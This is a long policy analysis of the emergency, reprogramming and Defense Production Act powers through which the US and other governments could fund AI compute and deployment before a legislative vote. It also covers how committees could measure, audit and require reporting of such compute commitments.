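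The case for calling the need unforeseen and urgent is mixed. New models use far more computing power than many experts expected a year or two earlier, but the agencies had also budgeted too little for suitable facilities in past years, which looks more like poor planning than an unforeseen need. Even with the money, cloud providers would need significant time to build classified data centres for the new chips, so waiting a few months for a vote would matter less than it seems. That construction time is also the best argument for the $800 million, since a provider that orders power and cooling equipment early can finish early.

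### What Congress did with the request

By early December 2026 Congress had not publicly approved the $9 billion. The September stopgap pays for "continuing projects and activities", according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 102 stops the Pentagon from using the stopgap money to start new programmes unless the law provides otherwise, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's staff summary, *Division A*. Much of the intelligence budget is part of the Pentagon's, so a large new chip purchase would normally have to wait.

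Section 127 may be an exception because it gives the Pentagon enough money to support "National Security Systems sought by the Administration". Federal law defines a national security system as a computer system used for work such as intelligence or military command, so a spy agency's AI cluster would qualify. But the summary gives no amount and does not mention chips, so the money may be for something else, such as replacing old encryption equipment. A member of the committee could find out by asking.

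In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported that the House had passed three of its twelve full-year spending bills, none of them the defence bill, and that the Senate had passed none. The Senate committee's defence bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Its public summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, is unlikely to show whether the bill funds the chips, because a secret item belongs in the classified annex. The chips could also be part of the $12.1 billion for classified programmes in the June war request, though officials have not said so.

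### The older emergency powers

Few of the older powers suit compute. The list of supplies in the Feed and Forage Act does not cover chips or software. A lawyer might argue that "fuel" includes diesel for a military data centre's generators, but the diesel would only keep existing machines running.

The Antideficiency Act's emergency exception covers people's work. During a shutdown, an agency could keep staff running an AI system that detects attacks on the power grid if stopping the system would imminently threaten life or property. Ordering a new computing cluster under the same exception would be much harder to defend.

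The Treasury Secretary's dealings through the Exchange Stabilization Fund must be consistent with American obligations to the International Monetary Fund on stable exchange rates. A loan to a cloud provider has no obvious connection with those obligations, even though the "instruments of credit and securities" in which the Secretary may deal include, on a literal reading, the bonds of a data centre company.

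Section 2808, the construction power that Trump used for the border wall, fits a data centre better than it fitted the wall. A computing centre built on a base to support troops used in an emergency could well be military construction. After the wall, however, Congress capped the projects at $500 million per emergency, or $100 million if they are all inside the United States, in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The Defense Secretary must notify congressional committees of the decision and the estimated cost.

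The Pentagon could also support a data centre without spending any money, by leasing land on a base. Its ordinary leasing law lets a company build there and pay its rent partly in services. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House defence spending bill now requires scrutiny of data centres proposed for military installations. An overseer should ask how much rent the company pays and in what form, since below-market rent is also a subsidy.

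Britain has the simplest lawful route. A department could ask for an advance from the Contingencies Fund, since the fund's rules don't exclude computing. The usual conditions on urgency, notice and repayment would apply.

### How the Defense Production Act finances industry

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a general American power to finance AI infrastructure. When chips are scarce, the priority that Title I gives to government orders may be more useful than money, but the government still has to pay for the chips.

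The financing is in Title III. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes loan guarantees under section 301, loans under section 302, and purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies under section 303. Recent administrations have relied mostly on section 303, which ordinarily works like this:

1. The president personally makes a finding that an item is essential to national defence, that industry will not supply it in time without help, and that federal support is the most practical way to get it.
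2. The executive tells the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee about the shortage in writing.
3. If support for that shortage adds up to more than $50 million, the committees must receive notice and Congress must pass a law allowing it.
4. The Defense Production Act Fund, an account in the Treasury, pays.

Loans and loan guarantees above $50 million need notice but no new law.

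The president can waive these requirements, including the one for a law, during a national emergency or by determining that a shortage would severely impair national defence. Joe Biden waived them for certain supply chains in February 2023, and Trump waived them in each of a series of energy findings in April 2026. Trump waived them again in October for oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). The $50 million threshold therefore seems to limit a president only if he chooses to follow it.

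A waiver adds no money to the Fund, however. If a department wants to put $300 million into a factory that makes cooling equipment for data centres, the waiver removes the need for a vote on the project, but the department still needs $300 million of appropriated money. Spending is therefore limited by the amount in the Fund. At the end of each fiscal year, any unobligated balance above $750 million, not counting money that Congress appropriated during that year, goes back to the Treasury.

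Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since 2020, including $10 billion in a 2021 pandemic law. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone, more than twice that total. The request includes $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for critical materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. A committee could ask what the remaining $11.6 billion is for. If Congress provided the full request, Title III could pay for a great deal of AI infrastructure.

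Title III exists to expand the supply of things the country needs for its defence. A chip factory or a plant making transformers for data centres fits that purpose well. The guarantee power expressly covers providers of critical infrastructure, which a data centre operator could claim to be. Renting accelerator-hours for an agency's own staff looks like ordinary procurement, and buying chatbot licences for a department is even further from Title III's purpose.

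A guarantee can also let a small appropriation support much larger loans, because federal credit rules charge the government's accounts only the expected cost of the guarantee, which may be a fraction of the loan. If officials expect to lose 10%, $750 million would support $7.5 billion of loans to data centre builders. The Act limits this by requiring an appropriations act to provide the expected cost in advance and to set a ceiling on the loans. Overseers who learn of a guarantee should ask to see that ceiling.

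### A billion dollars without instructions

In July 2025 Congress put $1 billion into the Fund through the tax and spending law without saying what the money was for. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) explains that Republicans left out any direction on its use so that the bill would not break the budget rules that governed it. The White House and Republican lawmakers had energy projects in mind. Energy Department announcements describe it as money for "energy-related projects deemed critical to national security", but those words are not in the law. The money remains available until 30 September 2027.

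| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | Not announced |

The announced amounts total $592 million, so at least $408 million was left in October, minus whatever the refinery receives. Several of the announcements came within weeks of the November election, in districts or states where Republicans faced close races. That is a reason to ask when officials chose the projects and what alternatives they considered, though it does not make the projects unlawful.

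The appropriation states no purpose, so these projects can be compared only with the purpose stated in the president's finding, which the executive itself writes.

It is unclear whether the April findings cover data centres. Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026), a post on a local news blog, describes a finding of 20 April as covering large-scale energy infrastructure, "including data centers". But data centres are missing from the post's list of what the finding treats as essential to national defence, which contains engineering, site preparation, permitting, manufacturing capacity and "enabling infrastructure". An Energy Department lawyer could easily argue that the list covers a data centre's power supply, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers chips.

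The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Trump's executive order of 23 July, had already directed the Commerce Secretary to offer financial support to large data centre projects. This could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy what the projects produce. A project would generally qualify if its sponsor committed at least $500 million and it needed more than 100 megawatts of new electricity. The order is subject to available appropriations, so the Commerce Secretary still needs a programme that Congress has funded.

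### Buying shares in suppliers

The Pentagon has also used Title III to buy shares, although section 303 does not mention share purchases. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, whose filings cite section 303 as the authority. Later deals involved weapons rather than minerals. A government that wanted secure access to compute could try to buy shares in a chipmaker or a data centre company in the same way.

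The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) provided the legal justification in an opinion explaining how the Pentagon could take stakes in companies, which Mueller (2026) revealed in the Semafor report *‘This pushes the boundaries’*. According to Burris's *White House legal memo fuels fears over Trump’s misuse of Pentagon funds*, OMB's general counsel, Mark Paoletta, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 2017 law and the president's constitutional powers, and argued that the spending would address a national security threat. A former Pentagon official told Semafor that before the MP Materials deal, officials had thought the Antideficiency Act might be an insurmountable obstacle.

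The case against the stakes is strong. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called their legal basis questionable at a hearing because the Act does not name equity investments, Defense One (2026) reports. Press (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, published eleven days before Semafor's report, but had to guess which arguments the Pentagon would use. Mueller (2026) found in *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power* that the Pentagon repeatedly asked for equity powers for its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies developing critical technology, and that Congress did not pass them. The administration's best reply is that section 303 lets the president "make provision" for support in broad terms. But if that language already covered equity stakes, it is hard to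 see why the Pentagon kept asking for equity powers.

The Senate's 2027 defence authorisation bill would let the Pentagon invest up to $500 million at a time in companies that produce critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026). The Pentagon could take no more than half of any company. The bill does not list AI companies or chipmakers, and if it passes in this form, it will be harder to argue that the older Act already covers them.

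The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken or announced stakes; 22 of the deals have still only been announced. Cato opposes the new power but wants to keep a clause that would give the defence committees the unredacted terms of past investments within 30 days. Overseers would need the same information for any stake in an AI company, because the share price would not show whether the government had also promised to buy computing time.

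### Deployment and the June directives

Agencies rarely need an emergency power to pay for AI deployment. The Pentagon buys most AI software for its commands with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs. A command that buys planning software for 5,000 staff at $1,000 each commits $5 million, and if its operating account still has money, it can probably sign the contract without telling a committee. If ten commands do the same, the department has committed $50 million, possibly without telling any committee.

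*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey 2026) describes Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which required rapid AI adoption across the government, and his national security memorandum three days later, which directed the security agencies to speed up their own adoption. Neither directive could provide funding. The $87.6 billion request of 24 June had no dedicated line for the AI software that the directives required. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

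Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and acknowledges the commercial interest, but the accounting point still holds. The war with Iran had drained the operating accounts, so officials told to adopt AI quickly had to take the money from something else or ask Congress for more. A department that signs software contracts first and then runs out of money for flying hours has created a small coercive deficiency, even if each contract was within budget when it was signed.

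Lackey wants a separate budget line for AI software, and overseers have their own reason to want one. Without it, AI licences are hard to identify in accounts that also pay for fuel and spare parts.

White House approval to use a model also does not give an agency authority to pay for it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat, but Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using the company's Mythos model. Her decision settled a policy dispute within the executive branch, but the NSA still needed an appropriation that covered payments to Anthropic under the classified contract the two sides were finalising in May.

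### What each power could pay for

| Power | Compute | Deployment | Most it could supply | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed and Forage Act | No | No | Generator fuel, with no dollar limit | Congress, immediately |
| Antideficiency Act exception | No | Staff running a vital system | No dollar limit | No rule of its own |
| Section 2808 construction | A data centre supporting troops | No | $500 million per emergency, or $100 million if all in the US | Committees, once the secretary decides |
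| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Only through a doubtful loan | No | $23.5 billion in Treasury securities | Monthly and annual reports |
| Intelligence reprogramming | Yes | Yes | $800 million known in 2026 | Committees, in secret |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Factories and power equipment, perhaps data centres | Doubtful | The Fund's balance, with at most $750 million normally carried over | Two committees, unless waived |
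| Ordinary operating money | Rented capacity | Yes | Whatever is left in the account | Usually only above a reprogramming threshold |
| UK Contingencies Fund | Yes | Yes | £17.1 billion in 2025–26 | Parliament, beforehand where possible |

### Paying for a national AI project

Some people want the government to do far more than buy chips for intelligence agencies. In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The proposal called for a vote by Congress, so it did not depend on emergency powers.

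In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project might cost. They assumed that the government would start it, pool private computing resources, and spend the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. That would be about $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's share of 0.4%, or about $244 billion at Apollo's 0.8%.

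Berg and Ho estimated that a project on this scale could use the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, which would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. By the end of 2027, the chips could together train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Berg and Ho assumed political support and investment, and they were not predicting that the project would happen. The estimate dates from July 2025, so its prices are already old.

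By a rough calculation, a president could spend $5.95 billion on an AI project before Congress had to vote. This assumes that the Defense Production Act Fund held its full $750 million of carried-over money and that all of it went to compute. The total also includes the spy agencies' $800 million, $100 million of emergency construction, and the $4.3 billion that the Pentagon wanted to move between its programmes in July. It equals 4.9% of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's level, so it would last about 18 days, or nine at Apollo's level.

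The 18-day estimate is generous, because moving the $4.3 billion needed Congress's approval. Adding the Exchange Stabilization Fund's $23.5 billion would extend it to about 88 days, unless a court or legal advice prevented the fund's use. Berg and Ho put the cost of generating 7.4 gigawatts at about $8 billion, so the last $408 million or so of the 2025 money would pay for roughly 380 megawatts. That could power a large data centre but would leave no money for its chips.

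A president could raise much more by interpreting ordinary appropriations broadly. The Senate committee's 2027 bill has $203 billion for military research, development and testing, and the Pentagon could reasonably argue that training AI models is research. Moving a tenth of that to compute would provide about $20 billion without using an emergency power. The services have separate research appropriations, so moving money between those appropriations would require transfer authority. But the Pentagon had $382.4 billion left over from earlier years in October 2025, which suggests how much appropriated money can be unused at any one time. General Groves also relied on existing accounts with broad titles when he began building the atomic bomb.

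Signing a contract for more than the accounts hold would be faster, but unlawful unless a statute allowed it. Suppose a department with $1 billion available reserves $10 billion of computing capacity over five years, under a contract that it can cancel for $3 billion. The department has committed the government to at least $3 billion, whatever the contract calls the payments. Congress could refuse to fund the rest, but the government would still owe the $3 billion and get no computing for it. A committee that learns of a long compute contract should therefore ask about the cancellation charge before the price.

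The government might also try to take capacity that private companies already have. The title of the Defense Production Act that allowed requisitioning lapsed in 1953, so Berg and Ho appear to be mistaken in suggesting that the Act lets the government requisition means of generating energy. The remaining titles let the government have its orders filled first, direct the allocation of scarce materials and provide finance. It would still have to pay for the orders that companies were required to fill first.

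### Europe's Article 122

The European Union has an emergency power under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission proposes a measure, the ministers of the member states adopt it in the Council, and the European Parliament has no vote. The article covers economic difficulties, particularly severe shortages of specific products, so it could plausibly cover a shortage of AI chips.

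The Council has used Article 122 for large sums. In 2020 it created a scheme to lend member states up to €100 billion to protect jobs during the pandemic. In May 2025 it approved €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, which can include artificial intelligence. That August, Parliament challenged the use of Article 122 for the defence loans in the EU's Court of Justice.

So the article could probably finance compute, at least through loans to governments for military use. But governments have to repay the loans from national budgets, which their parliaments approve. The EU could start borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund, which gave grants as well as loans, only after every member state had approved a higher ceiling on how much money it could call on from them. A project as large as the one Berg and Ho describe would probably need the same approval.

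### Did Congress choose this?

Defenders of the administration can argue, with a good deal of evidence, that most of this money was appropriated and that Congress chose to delegate broadly. Congress has reauthorised parts of the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, and it wrote the waiver that presidents of both parties now use. It also chose to put $1 billion into the Fund without instructions. The White House asked Congress first for the largest sum discussed here, the $9 billion for spy agencies.

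That argument is convincing for the reprogramming and for most of the energy projects, but less so for the shares, since Congress repeatedly declined to approve the power. The $1 billion had no instructions because Republicans chose a procedure that let them pass the bill without Democratic votes, and its budget rules discouraged them from writing any direction into the appropriation. Congress still made that choice, but the lack of instructions is weak evidence that members wanted the president to decide alone what the money was for.

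Congress can take some of this power back. The Senate committee's defence bill would move nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted as one-time mandatory spending into annual appropriations. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, H.R. 7688, would remove the waivers from Title III and stop the government from using the Act to acquire 15% or more of a company. It would also create a committee to study how AI and semiconductors affect national defence. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

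However, the bill would also weaken Congress's control over spending. It would raise the notice threshold to $100 million, abolish the rule that Congress must pass a law for larger section 303 deals, and let the Fund carry over $2 billion instead of $750 million. A president could no longer avoid telling the committees about a large data centre subsidy, but would no longer formally need Congress to approve it. That may be a fair trade, given how often presidents have waived that requirement. Members who want a real vote on compute would do better to specify compute funding, with an amount, in the appropriation.

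The stopgap extended the Defense Production Act only until 11 December 2026, according to the draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Unless Congress acts by then, most of the Act's powers will lapse, as they did in October and November 2025. Another short extension would leave the waivers unchanged.

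## Measuring and reporting emergency commitments of compute

In February 1945 Robert Patterson told a House subcommittee how much the atomic bomb project had cost and very little else. A committee told only that the spy agencies moved $800 million into computing is in much the same position. To judge the commitment, it needs to know how much computing the money bought, who is using it and for what. The use can change after the agency has signed the contract.

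### Why compute is harder to see than a weapon

When the Army gives away 107 Bradleys, its inventory falls by 107, and an auditor can check this against serial numbers. An agency that rents compute receives no equipment for an auditor to count. Chips in Virginia may process a request from an analyst in Germany and run a bank's workload an hour later.

A department can also rent compute in amounts as small as one chip for an hour, so a large commitment, like the Pentagon's spending on software licences, may consist of purchases too small to report. Guidance that the Senate Appropriations Committee published with the 2026 defence spending bill sets the Pentagon's reprogramming threshold at $15 million. It calls for quarterly reports on the procurement and research accounts but only annual reports on the operating accounts, which pay for most of the Pentagon's AI software.

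The government can also get compute without an ordinary purchase. A cloud company may offer an agency free credits to win its business, and using them leaves no payment on record. An overseer should ask what law or agreement let the agency accept the credits, since the Antideficiency Act restricts voluntary services. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require a supplier to fill its order first. This looks like a normal purchase in the accounts, but the customers whose orders are delayed bear the extra cost.

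The Army may soon take payment in kind from developers that build data centres on its land. It told CoStar News that this is part of its negotiations and that developers would be free to sell excess capacity. Analysts said this makes the deals harder to value than cash rent. If part of the rent is computing time, the Army could receive it for years without recording a payment.

For compute on classified networks, the contract, the invoices and the building's address may all be secret. The few legislators whom officials brief then have no outside figures to compare with the briefing.

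Compute is awkward to oversee because an agency can give it a new purpose without signing anything. Suppose an agency rents 10 million accelerator-hours to translate captured documents, and in June an official tells staff to use the remaining hours to rank targets for air strikes. The supplier, price and account stay the same, and no money moves, so there is no reprogramming to report. The new use might violate the purpose statute if the appropriation was for something narrower, but an auditor with only the financial records would not find out.

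You can't tell from the Pentagon's payments to Elon Musk's company xAI whether it uses the company's chatbot, Grok, to draft memos or to strike targets. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has paid xAI at least $200 million. It also quotes Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, who wrote that the department had used Grok to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. His statement was part of a legal filing that supported xAI's attempt to avoid permitting rules.

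### What stays visible

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls compute "detectable" because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in a big building that uses a lot of power, and "quantifiable" because engineers can measure and report how much computing a system has done. The paper mainly considers how governments could monitor developers, but a government's own chips need the same kind of buildings and just as much electricity.

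Fort Bliss in Texas shows how much information about a compute project can be public. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names the investment firm Carlyle as the prospective builder, gives the size of the site as about 1,384 acres and states that the company will finance and operate the centre. An Army official told reporters that the target was about 100 megawatts "on the compute side" by 2027, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Local journalists reported that the centre could eventually need more power than all of El Paso. In May, Escobar (2026), who represents the city in Congress, wrote to the Army Secretary about the project's scope, infrastructure demands and security. As with the land that General Groves took in Tennessee, people who live next to a project notice it and can complain to officials.

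Electricity data may also improve. According to the American Public Power Association, the House committee used its report on the energy spending bill to tell the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, to propose a way to collect data from data centres, including how much power they use.

However, a building and a power line only set an upper limit on the compute in use. The eight-chip Nvidia H100 server that Berg and Ho used for their power estimate draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, 100 megawatts could run about 78,000 chips, but outsiders could not tell whether the Army was using that many or only 500.

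### What $800 million buys

At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, $800 million buys about 267 million accelerator-hours, enough to run about 30,400 accelerators continuously for a year (8,760 hours).

Actual prices vary widely, even for the same chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices for 17 chip models at 75 providers. In November 2026 the median was $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for the group released between 2020 and 2023, which includes the H100. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists H100s from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, with Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97.

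The power column in the table below uses the same server figure plus the 10% that Berg and Ho add for cooling and other overhead, which comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Price per accelerator-hour | Hours for $800 million | Chips running for a year | Power at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (assumed) | 267 million | 30,400 | 43 MW |
| $1.60 (2020–2023 chips, median) | 500 million | 57,100 | 80 MW |
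| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid H100) | 134 million | 15,300 | 21 MW |
| $5.45 (newest chips, median) | 147 million | 16,800 | At least 24 MW |

The last row is the closest to what the spy agencies wanted, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are in the newest group. Its power figure is a minimum, since Blackwell chips draw more power than H100s. Its price is also rough. It may be too low, because Sarı's newest group includes a gaming card, the RTX 5090, which probably pulls the median down, and because a classified data centre costs more to run than a commercial one, though a buyer spending $800 million would expect a discount on posted prices. Even so, a committee that assumed $3 would expect almost twice as much computing as the newest chips would provide at $5.45.

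The date of signing also affects how much compute a commitment buys. Tunguz, a venture investor, reported that the market price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. The same $800 million would have bought 346 million hours at the first price and 162 million at the second. An agency with a real need for the chips could reasonably cite that increase as a reason to sign early. A committee should ask for the market price on the day of signing, because a price that looks high months later may have been low at the time, or the reverse.

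An annual average also doesn't show how many chips the agency uses at once. The 267 million hours could be 10,000 chips for three years, which would suit an agency using a model to answer staff questions all day, or 365,000 chips for a month, which would suit training a very large model. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100s running for 100 days could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. At that rate, 30,400 chips would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ in the same time, close to the 4 × 10²⁶ they give for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025. That comparison is dated, but a single reprogramming could have paid for a training run of that size with 265 days of computing left over.

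### What an auditor could confirm

| Fact | Evidence from outside | Records the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Price and supplier | USAspending.gov, if the contract is unclassified | The agency's contract file |
| Number of chips | An upper limit, from the building and its power supply | The provider's inventory |
| Hours used | None | The provider's bills and usage logs |
| Training models or running them | At most a hint, from how steady the power use is | The provider's technical logs |
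| Which office used the chips | None | The provider's account list, matched to agency staff |
| What the work was for | Occasional testimony or court filings | The agency's own records |

For the spy agencies' $800 million, the first row would be empty too, because the contract is presumably secret. Someone who knew which of Amazon's separate buildings served the classified networks could still learn something from their power supply. A building with only 10 megawatts of power could not be running 30,000 chips, even if officials had told the committee it was. Such outside evidence is better for disproving a claim than for confirming one.

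The provider's records can be used to fill in the middle rows but not the last. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a provider can probably work out whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the customer has used, from data that cloud companies mostly collect already for billing and managing their machines. A provider cannot currently learn what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

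In the translation example, the logs might show no change, since translating documents and ranking targets can both involve running a trained model. An auditor would have to ask the agency what it was using the model for and check the answer against the staff accounts that sent the requests.

### Why a limit in dollars drifts

Congress usually limits emergency powers with a sum of money, which buys more computing if the price falls. Berg and Ho assume that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. Suppose Congress set a $500 million limit in 2027, intending to allow one large training run. After five years, the same limit would allow 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, runs of that size without another vote.

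Rental prices since 2024 have not all followed this long trend in hardware purchase prices. Between October 2024 and November 2026, Sarı's median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, so $100 million bought 67% more hours at the end than at the start. The median for the 2020–2023 group rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, so $100 million bought 18 million hours instead of 47 million, although each hour on a newer chip does more work. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in the spring of 2026, reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40% and attributed the rise to a surge in demand for AI models. Measured in hours, the limit therefore loosened for old chips and tightened for new ones.

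A legislature could limit both dollars and accelerator-hours, and stop the spending when either limit is reached. The hour limit would be reached first if prices fell enough, and the dollar limit if they rose enough. The hours should be measured in terms of one named chip, with a published table for converting the others, because otherwise an agency could double its computing by renting newer chips. How much faster a new chip is depends on the task, so an official who wanted room under the limit could choose the most favourable comparison for the table. The Pentagon similarly found $6.2 billion for Ukraine by changing how it priced old vehicles. Congress should therefore make an agency that does not buy the compute responsible for the table.

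In-kind compute also needs a price. If the Army took a tenth of the first 100 megawatts at Fort Bliss as rent, it would have about 7,800 chips, or 69 million chip-hours a year. Those would be worth $110 million at $1.60 an hour and $410 million at Amazon's $5.97. The Army would prefer the higher figure when defending the lease as a good deal and the lower one when explaining why it had stayed under a limit. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly price for each of three chips, averaged across many sellers and designed not to jump when the mix of listings changes. A similar index would be a reasonable reference for valuing rent. But Congress would probably not want a private newsletter's calculation to decide whether an official had broken the law, so a statistical agency would have to produce its own index or check the private one.

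### Tools designed for watching private companies

Most proposals for tracking compute aim to let governments see what AI developers are doing. These proposals need some rethinking when the government is the customer.

#### Providers as record-keepers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep records of large customers' use and, in some cases, report it to the authorities. The same record-keeping would work for government customers, because a provider meters the Army's use in the same way as a start-up's. But in their scheme the provider reports to the executive, which would learn nothing new from a report about its own agencies, so records of emergency commitments would have to go to the legislature or its auditors. Federal contracts commonly let GAO examine the contractor's records on the deal, so ordinary purchases would not require a new legal right of access. Access to records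 of intelligence contracts would be harder to get, because the agencies have often resisted GAO.

The proposal also does not cover a large part of deployment. Heim and colleagues define compute providers as companies that rent out hardware, and exclude services that sell access to a finished model. If an agency buys chatbot licences, the AI company is the cloud provider's customer, and the agency's use is counted only as part of that company's total. An auditor who wanted the government's share would have to get it from the AI company, probably as a count of users or of text processed.

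#### Customer checks

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Similar checks would help only where a contractor or reseller rents compute on an agency's behalf, since the provider might see only the name of a consulting firm. When an agency such as the Air Force has its own account, the provider usually knows who the customer is. A contract clause requiring the contractor to name the agency would provide the same information at much lower cost.

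#### Reporting large training runs

The same order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. The 100-day run in the $800 million example would have crossed that threshold, so a similar duty to report to Congress would reveal a secret national project of the kind Berg and Ho describe. But it would miss nearly everything else, because an agency that has a trained model can spend a year's budget running it without any single job coming near the threshold. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own proposals, which is that governing compute is a poor way to deal with small, specialised military systems that use little of it.

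They also list an international registry of AI chips. For chips that a government owns, this amounts to an inventory with serial numbers, which the Army and the Air Force did not have in full for the equipment they sent to Ukraine. A department that buys chips for $800 million should be able to say where they are, and a committee can demand that list because producing it requires no new technology. For rented chips, the list would belong to the provider.

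#### AI tools for legislative staff

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could let Congress, the courts and the public examine large, technical records at a much lower cost. He writes that until now overseers have often checked only that an agency left a paper trail, because few of them could follow the substance. A model might be suited to the tedious work of checking a year of cloud bills against contracts. A committee with three staff could ask it for every charge that matched no reported purpose, and a person could then check, say, 40 results instead of 200,000 lines.

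The tool can only work on records the committee has, and for emergency compute the main difficulty is getting them. Committee staff would need to run it on a classified system for much of the material. They would also need to test it first on bills with known errors, because its output would not show that it had missed a charge. In a market with few suppliers, it is quite possible that the company selling the tool would also be the one whose bills it checks, which would be a conflict of interest.

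Caputo counts 3,611 AI uses that federal agencies reported for 2025, 445 of which the agencies rated high-impact. That inventory largely excludes defence and intelligence systems, but a committee could ask civilian agencies to add the compute cost of each entry, and could then compare the listed purposes with later use.

### A draft reporting rule

The rule below would apply when an agency commits compute or AI deployment funding under an emergency provision, or by transfer or reprogramming, before Congress has voted for that purpose. It would cover credits, rent in kind and guarantees as well as contracts. The threshold would be $15 million, the same as the Pentagon's reprogramming figure, or 3 million accelerator-hours, about 340 chips running for a year. Purchases from the same supplier within twelve months would count together, so five commands that each spent $12 million with that supplier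 would have to report.

| Element | What the agency must do | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Report dollars committed, including cancellation charges, hours by chip model, and the most chips it will use at once | Low, as most figures are on the bill | Vendors sell many AI services by user or by amount of text, so the agency may not know the hours |
| Purpose | Name the programme, and state whether the agency will train models, test them or run them | A few staff hours for each contract | Rivals learn what the government is working on, or officials write something vague |
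| Recipient | Name the supplier, the data centre's owner and the office using the compute | Suppliers must collect details from subcontractors | Commercial confidentiality and the security of sites |
| Change of use | Give notice within 15 days when over a tenth of a quarter's hours goes to an unreported purpose | The highest of the seven, because staff must label work by purpose | Shared systems switch tasks every hour |
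| Deadline | Send a first notice within 7 days of signing, a full plan within 60 days and updates every quarter | Low for the notice, more for the plan | The first figures will be wrong |
| Classified annex | Send secret details to the committees and cleared GAO auditors, and publish a yearly total | Cleared staff and secure computers | Even a total may help a rival |
| Expiry | Stop after 90 days unless Congress passes a law | Cancellation charges and dearer short contracts | A divided Congress could switch off a system that troops need |

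Hours are a poor unit for licences, so the simplest answer is to let the agency report in whatever unit the vendor bills. A report of ten thousand licences at $1,000 each is useful without a figure for hours. Requiring officials to choose between training, testing and running models limits how vague they can be about purpose, and the programme they name should match one in the budget request. A clerk should send back a purpose as broad as that of Japan's pandemic reserve, which was for "any situation".

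Compute reporting needs a change-of-use notice, which weapons reporting does not, and agencies would dislike this element most. They would give notice only after the change, so no commander would have to wait for permission, and a requirement for committee approval would be invalid after *Chadha* anyway. Setting the trigger at a tenth of a quarter's hours excludes the hourly switching. Caputo proposes something similar for regulators, a "material-model-change trigger" that would determine when an update to an AI system amounts to changing the rule it applies and so needs a new public process. Under both proposals, somebody inside the agency has to decide what counts as a material change. Provider logs can be used to check part of that decision, because they would probably show a move from running models to training them, but an auditor would have to sample the work to check the rest.

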